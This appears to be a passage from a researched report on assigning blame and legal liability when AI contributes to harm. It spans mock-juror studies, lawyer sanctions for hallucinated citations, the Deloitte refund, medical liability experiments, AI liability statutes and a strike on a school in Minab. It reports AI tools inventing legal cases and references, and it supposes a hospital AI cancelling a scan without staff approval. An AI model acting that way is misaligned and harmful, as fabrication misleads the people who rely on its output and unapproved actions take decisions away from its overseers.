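Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. Across all individual judgements, participants assigned it fault 25% of the time. They blamed it more often when its action had contributed to the harm, as in the lost-records case (37%), than in a diet-plan case where it had given a suitable warning (10%). People who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were at most slightly more likely to assign fault to one.

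Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with the same answer to a case about a leaked manuscript, but reacted in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
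| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant who ended with 55% for the deployer had moved the AI system's entire share to it. The one who chose 12%, 47% and 41% had kept the other parties' shares in almost exactly the same proportions to one another. The last participant reduced the deployer's share and increased the victim's and the user's by a combined amount larger than the AI system's share had been.

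Whether the 12–47–41 answer counts as moving blame to the victim and the user depends on the benchmark. If the deployer should take the AI system's whole share, the answer counts, as do 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI system (71 of 97). If the system's share should be removed and the other shares kept in the same proportion to each other, the answer doesn't count, and the figure falls to 27% (26 of 95). The second calculation excludes two judgements that had given the AI system all the fault, since they left no proportions to preserve.

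The 27% figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about who was to blame. The 73% figure is more relevant to someone who thinks companies should answer for what their AI systems do, because even a proportional split leaves the victim with less money. Both figures may include some ordinary second thoughts, because no comparison group answered again with the option of blaming the AI system still available.

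### What a share of fault is worth

The rules for converting shares of fault into damages can make these shifts much more costly. Suppose a juror divides the fault for a $100,000 loss as 30% for the AI system, 40% for the deployer, 20% for the user and 10% for the victim. The juror then learns that the AI system's 30% must be reassigned.

Nguyen and colleagues showed some participants two relatively simple rules. Under *comparative negligence*, the court deducts the victim's share of the fault from the compensation. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only for their own share, even if the other defendant has no money. The alternative to proportionate liability is *joint and several liability*, which lets the victim collect everything they are owed from any defendant at fault. The table combines comparative negligence with each of the last two rules.

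| Who takes the AI system's 30% | Final fault: deployer / user / victim | Victim recovers if everyone can pay | If the user has no money: proportionate liability | If the user has no money: joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 70 / 20 / 10 | $90,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| All three, in proportion | 57.1 / 28.6 / 14.3 | $85,700 | $57,100 | $85,700 |
| User | 40 / 50 / 10 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
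| Victim | 40 / 20 / 40 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

Moving the AI system's share of fault from the deployer to the victim costs the victim $30,000. Moving it to the user doesn't change the victim's award, but the victim still loses $30,000 if the user can't pay and liability is proportionate. Joint and several liability protects the victim when the user can't pay, but it doesn't restore money the victim lost by being assigned the AI system's share.

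Under *contributory negligence*, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. The victim in this example already had 10% of the fault, so they would get nothing in any of the four rows. The AI system's share matters most under this rule when a juror would otherwise have found the victim blameless, because moving one percentage point of fault from the AI system to the victim then costs the victim the full $100,000.

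These rules also have intermediate versions. One bars victims from compensation only if they are at least 50% at fault, which wouldn't affect anyone in the table. Another applies joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. The deployer reaches that threshold if it takes the AI system's share or if everyone takes a proportional part of it, but not if the user takes it all. In that last case, if the user can't pay, the victim would recover $40,000 instead of $90,000.

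Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when jurors move the AI system's fault to a user with no money. It wouldn't help in the 23 of 97 judgements where participants moved the fault only to the victim. It could also leave a small company paying nearly all of a loss it was only slightly to blame for.

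### Whether jurors adjust the facts

A juror who dislikes a rule's result could change the percentages to avoid it. In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues taught participants the rules and showed them a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars. A third of participants saw only the two simple rules, and the others saw one rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence.

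Participants who had learned about the threshold moved a party across it in 10 of 258 judgements (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who hadn't. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect by itself, but the combined results suggested an increase of about four percentage points in findings that favoured the victim, with a plausible range from almost zero to nearly eight.

The people who crossed a threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for everything the victim was owed. The participant justified this by assuming, with no basis in the case, that the deployer had led the user to believe the data would be safe. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to keep the compensation, and repeated their earlier reasons almost word for word. If real jurors did this,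 a judge probably couldn't detect it from their explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault for innocent companies under joint and several liability. Participants who learned that rule had initially assigned the deployer no fault in 58 judgements, and they changed only two of these. This result is encouraging but limited, because participants didn't know whether the user in their case had money, and the main reason to want the company found at fault is that the user can't pay.

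### Imagined cases and real mistakes

In all of these experiments, people read short stories about harm that hadn't happened to them. Someone whose job is at risk may be less willing to accept blame than someone imagining work at a bank. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, studied how people explain their own mistakes. Ren had 342 students answer reasoning questions, two-thirds of them with ChatGPT's help, and then told them how they had done. Ren measured how far students credited themselves for correct answers while blaming ChatGPT or the task for wrong ones. The average score was 0.42 for students who simply used ChatGPT and 0.21 for those who also had to reflect briefly before their final answer. Reflection also reduced how often they accepted wrong advice, from 62.4% to 39.7%.

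Students therefore seem fairly willing to blame AI for their own errors, at least when the stakes are low. This doesn't refute the loan studies, because Ren had no group working with a human partner, and students might have blamed a classmate even more. But it gives reason to doubt that pairing a person with AI overcomes the tendency to avoid blame. Dong and Bocian, whom Nyilasy and colleagues cite, also found in 2024 that people attributed moral responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's.

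The studies' samples and scenarios also limit their findings. Nguyen and colleagues recruited online participants with at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Those who remained were probably better than a typical jury at following the legal instructions. They also decided alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and argue with one another. Nyilasy and colleagues tested only loan processing, and Carro and Lagnado's main scenarios all involved the same hacked bank.

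Nguyen and colleagues *preregistered* their study, which means they published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister theirs, and there is no record that Liu and Li did. The difference in the first loan study could fairly easily be a fluke, but the same pattern appeared in three more studies, mostly with much larger effects. The lack of preregistration is therefore a bigger concern for the autonomy explanation, which rests on a single study, than for the basic finding.

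### Whether disclosure changes blame

None of these experiments tested whether people get less blame if they disclose their use of AI before anything goes wrong. Participants learned about the AI system as part of the story, and the researchers didn't vary whether the user had told anyone. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people were trusted less when their AI use was exposed than when they disclosed it themselves, but trust isn't the same as blame for a particular harm.

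Disclosing AI use could reduce blame by letting a manager or client check the work, which would make them partly responsible for missing an error. It could also increase blame by showing that the person knew AI was involved and so should have been more careful. Colleagues may also be suspicious of the person's motive. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* suggests that co-workers may worry that a person whose work is closely entangled with an AI system's is using AI to shift blame if results are poor. This is a hypothesis about AI use in general, not a finding about disclosure.

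A study could test this by varying the bank story. The employee would approve the same discriminatory loans in every version, but would either tell the manager about the AI system beforehand or leave the auditors to discover it. Participants would rate the employee's and the manager's blame separately, so researchers could see whether disclosure reduced the employee's blame or only added to the manager's. The study would also need a version in which the employee disclosed the AI use and listed what they had checked, since disclosure alone might look like an attempt to make the manager do the checking.

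## What courts, regulators and professions do after harm

Courts have dealt with hundreds of lawyers who had to decide how open to be about AI errors in their filings. Law has the longest record of punishment for AI errors of any profession, from cases in which lawyers filed invented citations. The penalties in these cases depend heavily on what the lawyers did once someone noticed.

### How many cases, and how large the penalties

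In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The case made the problem famous. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began a public database of similar decisions in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

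Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Some ended in a warning. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so the number of cases is not a count of punished lawyers.

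Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them, about 20%. A sum of money was recorded in 158 entries, some of which were also among those 116, and the median was $3,000. These sums include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees, so they don't measure punishment alone.

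The largest financial penalty was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case about a family winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that three briefs in that case, filed over five months, contained a total of 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a different case, in which an appeals court charged each lawyer $15,000, on top of double costs and more than $30,000 in opponents' fees. Non-financial penalties can be more serious. A British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions, according to Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*.

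Some of these penalties also hurt clients, who rarely had any chance to check the citations. One New York judge ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations, and a client whose case ends this way can lose far more than the lawyer. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

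The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. The fourth quarter had only 117 by late November, but that figure is probably too low. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of those must belong to earlier quarters. More of the recent cases will presumably turn up later.

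### Three lawyers in Delaware

In a Delaware case reported in November 2026, a federal court discovered AI-generated legal authorities in a brief from the previous year. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct but fined only two of them, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was *local counsel*, a lawyer admitted in the district who helps colleagues from elsewhere bring a case there. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

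He received the brief late and was willing to answer for it. Both facts were in his favour, though it's hard to know how much each one counted. Because the brief reached him late, he had contributed little to the errors and had little time to find them. That is a fairly weak excuse by itself, because a lawyer can refuse to file something unread. If courts always accepted it, firms would have a reason to send their local counsel everything at the last minute. His willingness to answer for the brief seems the better reason for leniency, since he could easily have used the late delivery to blame the other two.

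The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found several false citations in memoranda from two lawyers. One of them had joined as local counsel and filed a motion with his own electronic credentials. The judge ordered the other lawyer to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service. Local counsel had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers as a "lesson", according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

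Courts can also sanction local counsel over hallucinated citations. In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides filed them, and the judge sanctioned and disqualified all four lawyers, including local counsel. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Pox on Everyone's House* (2026) reports that the judge also faulted the lawyers for not verifying the citations.

Accepting responsibility doesn't guarantee the lightest penalty. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that in a Kansas patent case, the lawyer who accepted responsibility paid the largest fine, $5,000, and lost his admission to the court, while two colleagues paid $3,000 each. Local counsel in Delaware took responsibility for other people's mistakes, but for someone who made the mistake, taking responsibility is closer to a confession, which may reduce the penalty but also shows the judge whom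 to punish.

### Carelessness, AI use and dishonesty

The table compares the Delaware decision with seven other cases. The details of *Mata*, *Fletcher*, *Lnu* and *Crabill* come mostly from Vaquill AI's reading of the orders.

| Case | What went wrong in the filing | What the lawyer did afterwards | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Disruptive Resources*, Delaware, 2026 | Wrong AI-drafted arguments, but no invented cases | Disclosed the errors quickly | Warning only |
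| Delaware, reported November 2026 | Invented authorities | Local counsel took responsibility | No fine for local counsel, $3,000 each for the others |
| *Fletcher*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Hallucinated material | Was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Mata*, New York, 2023 | Invented cases | Made false and misleading statements | $5,000 |
| *Lnu*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Hallucinated material | Made false statements about AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
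| *Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Errors found before the hearing | Kept quiet, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette*, Oregon, 2025 | 15 invented cases, eight false quotations | Deleted the fake cases but kept the claims they supported | $110,204, including fees |
| Ohio, November 2026 | Four invented cases | Evaded the court's questions, and neglected other clients | Indefinite suspension |

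None of these courts punished a lawyer simply for using AI. Carelessness was enough to break the rules, and dishonesty afterwards usually made the penalty worse. But the cases differ in how many citations were false and how much work they made for others, so the table alone can't show how much dishonesty added to the penalties. The judges' explanations are better evidence. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The *Lnu* court made a similar remark about disclosing the AI use and apologising.

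Choe-Groves gave the most lenient ruling, in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a patent case in the same Delaware court. A lawyer at a small firm used an AI tool called Strongsuit to outline a brief, find helpful passages in a deposition and write a first draft. He edited the draft by jumping from section to section and missed a page that argued for the wrong meaning of a patent term. When he noticed, he told the other side, and the parties then told the court. The judge declined to sanction him because he disclosed the errors quickly, was not evasive and took full responsibility.

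He still caused some harm, because the other side spent time answering arguments he later withdrew. The judge also distinguished his mistake from inventing cases, so his openness might not have been enough if the citations had been fake. Errors like his may make up a larger share of mistakes as tools stop inventing citations. They are harder to catch, because a citation checker won't flag an argument that contradicts the client's position if every case it cites is real.

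The Ohio suspension is at the other extreme, and AI had a fairly small part in it. On 24 November 2026, the state's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), when a federal judge asked for copies, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases with different courts, years or names, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked.

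The federal court fined the lawyer $7,500 in 2025. But the disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, and she owed more than $647,000 in judgments, most of it to a couple whose roofing dispute she had mishandled. The fine was about 1% of that total, and she hadn't paid any of it by her disciplinary hearing. Saying that she lost her licence for using ChatGPT, or even for failing to check it, would therefore be misleading. The invented cases came from carelessness, and she might have kept her licence if they had been the only problem.

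The six-month suspension in *Lnu* had more to do with AI, though it also punished dishonesty. It led the Board of Immigration Appeals, a tribunal within the US Department of Justice, to suspend one of the lawyers from practising before the immigration courts for the same six months (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*). A lawyer may have to answer for the same brief to the judge, the client and other courts or tribunals, and each can add to the penalty.

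### Deloitte's refund

When a consulting firm's report contains errors, the client usually has to notice them and then negotiate, because no judge reads the footnotes. In Deloitte's case, an outsider noticed them. The firm's report for Australia's employment department reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told the media that the report was full of fabricated references. One was a nonexistent book attributed to a legal scholar Rudge knew.

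The version published in July 2025 did not mention AI. A corrected version published that October disclosed in its methods section that the team had used a tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that the department itself had licensed and hosted. It also removed the invented court quotation and the false references. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong but, according to the Associated Press story carried by Newsday, didn't answer when asked whether AI had caused the errors. AI very likely invented the references, but Deloitte did not admit this.

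The department's licence complicates the question of disclosure. Some officials presumably knew the consultants had access to the tool, and perhaps that they were using it. But a client who permits the use of a tool still doesn't know which passages came from it or whether anyone checked them, so the October disclosure would have been far more useful in July.

The refund did not settle whether Deloitte had broken its contract, either by not disclosing its use of AI in the first version or by getting the references wrong. A lawyer has a duty to check a brief whatever the client agreed, whereas a consultant's duties to the client depend largely on the contract. A client that wants a refund for undisclosed AI use, and not only for errors, would be wise to put that in the contract.

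### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Lawyers can avoid most of these penalties by looking up their citations. A doctor often can't check an AI recommendation as conclusively, and may have to accept or reject it before anyone knows the right answer. If the patient is harmed, a jury judges the decision with hindsight.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors react when an AI system recommends a treatment and the patient comes to harm. Each person in a representative sample of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories, in which the system recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

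| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends standard care | Patient gets standard care | Patient gets nonstandard care |
| AI recommends nonstandard care | Patient gets nonstandard care | Patient gets standard care |

When the system recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. This is unsurprising, because doctors who rejected the advice had also departed from normal practice. When the system recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the usual treatment got no similar protection. Jurors apparently gave some weight to both normal practice and the AI system's advice, so when the two conflicted, doctors risked liability whichever they followed.

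In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI system had also missed it, and in others the system had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

| Missed condition | Sided with the patient when AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when AI found it |
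|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

A radiologist whose AI system made the same mistake fared about as well as one who worked without AI, so the AI's agreement gave little protection. Radiologists fared much worse when the AI had disagreed with them and was right.

It is partly reasonable to blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed after dismissing a correct warning than for missing one without a warning, because the warning gave a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the system gives false alarms. Suppose it reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. If it flags 95 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 590 warnings, and 495 of them are false. Dismissing a warning would then be right 84% of the time, but juries would hear only about cases where it was wrong. Bernstein and colleagues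 found that participants were less inclined to side with the patient over a dismissed warning if they knew the system's false-alarm rate, so defence lawyers have a good reason to present it.

Together, the experiments suggest that doctors can be blamed whether they follow or reject unusual AI advice. A doctor who follows it may harm a patient by departing from normal practice, while one who rejects it leaves a record that a better decision was available. The evidence for the second risk is stronger. The radiology study didn't include a patient harmed by an unnecessary operation after a false alarm, so it can't show whether following the system would have been safer in court. If doctors believe it is safer, they may order extra tests for all 590 patients, including the 495 who have nothing wrong with them, which would protect the doctors more than those patients.

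In a real trial, expert evidence about what a competent doctor would have done could shrink or enlarge these effects. Neither study shows how often doctors lose such cases or how much they pay.

### Who has to prove what

An injured patient may also want to sue the hospital or the company that made the AI system. The rules differ mainly in what the patient must prove and which defenses the defendant may use. One recent rule removes a defense, another divides fault between companies, and a third makes it easier to prove that a product was defective.

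| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the injured person must prove | Effect on the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code section 1714.46 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Whatever the ordinary claim requires, such as negligence, causation and loss | Can't use the AI system's autonomy as a defence |
| Colorado section 6-1-1707 | Enacted in 2026 | Unlawful discrimination under existing state law | Developers and deployers bear fault in proportion to their part |
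| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 | A defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness | Can be liable without having been careless |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have been fault and damage, with help on causation | Would have had to rebut a presumed causal link |

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a hospital's AI system cancels a patient's scan without staff approval and the patient is injured as a result, the hospital can't defend itself by saying that the system acted autonomously. It can still argue that the patient would have suffered the same injury anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation or that someone else was at fault.

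The patient therefore still has to prove that the hospital was negligent. The rule stops companies from blaming the machine itself, but if nobody could have predicted what the system did, they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If that argument succeeds, the old worry about responsibility gaps could return.

Colorado's rule, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as part of the 2026 law that replaced the state's AI Act, is narrower. It covers claims under state antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. If a lender's system rejects applicants unlawfully, the court divides fault between the developer and the lender according to what each did wrong. A developer that hid a known bias would presumably bear more of the fault, as would a lender that switched off the recommended checks. Neither could shift fault to the AI system, although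 some of the mock jurors wanted to assign it a share.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes more. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This would be very hard for a patient who can't see how a diagnostic system works, so the directive helps in three ways:

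- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

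The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict that defence. A manufacturer that keeps control of a system through updates can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after the sale. The old 1985 directive still governs products that were on the market before the changeover, so courts will apply both directives for years.

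The new directive wouldn't help with most failures in writing and consulting. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they didn't use professionally. Australia's employment department couldn't have used a law like this against Deloitte, because the department is an organisation and its loss was financial. Information is also not a product, according to the directive's preamble, so a reader couldn't sue under the directive over false quotations in an e-book. It's less clear how a court would treat a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, since the advice is information but the chatbot is software.

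The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more of these cases because it dealt with claims based on fault and wasn't limited to defective products. A claimant would still have had to show that a company or user had breached a duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the damage. But if the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed a causal link between them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by a careless deployer in the EU must rely on national law, where they may have to prove that link.

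### The school in Minab

These rules are not much use when the harm happens in a war. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children.

The strike and the deaths are established, but the explanation comes from press reports. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

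Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, The Next Web reported. Both companies have an obvious interest in avoiding blame, and neither statement rules out that the software showed an old record to someone who trusted it.

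Who might be responsible depends on which of the reported causes are true, and more than one could be. If the intelligence was out of date, the analysts who maintained the target records may have been careless or lacked newer images. If someone ignored a warning, more of the responsibility would fall on whoever received it and had the power to stop the strike. Over-reliance on AI could be the fault of the officer who approved the target, the commanders who set the pace or a supplier that overstated what its system could do.

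The pace alone doesn't show whether anyone had time to review this target properly. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would leave a single officer no time for a real sign-off. But if 50 teams had shared the work, each would have had more than an hour per target. An investigator would need to know how many people reviewed this target, how long they spent and what the system showed them. If the approving officer had only seconds and no sign that the record was old, blaming that officer would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

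The families are unlikely to get these answers from an American court. American law bars most claims for damages over the military's combat activities, and military contractors can often use related defences. That leaves the military's investigation of its own decision.
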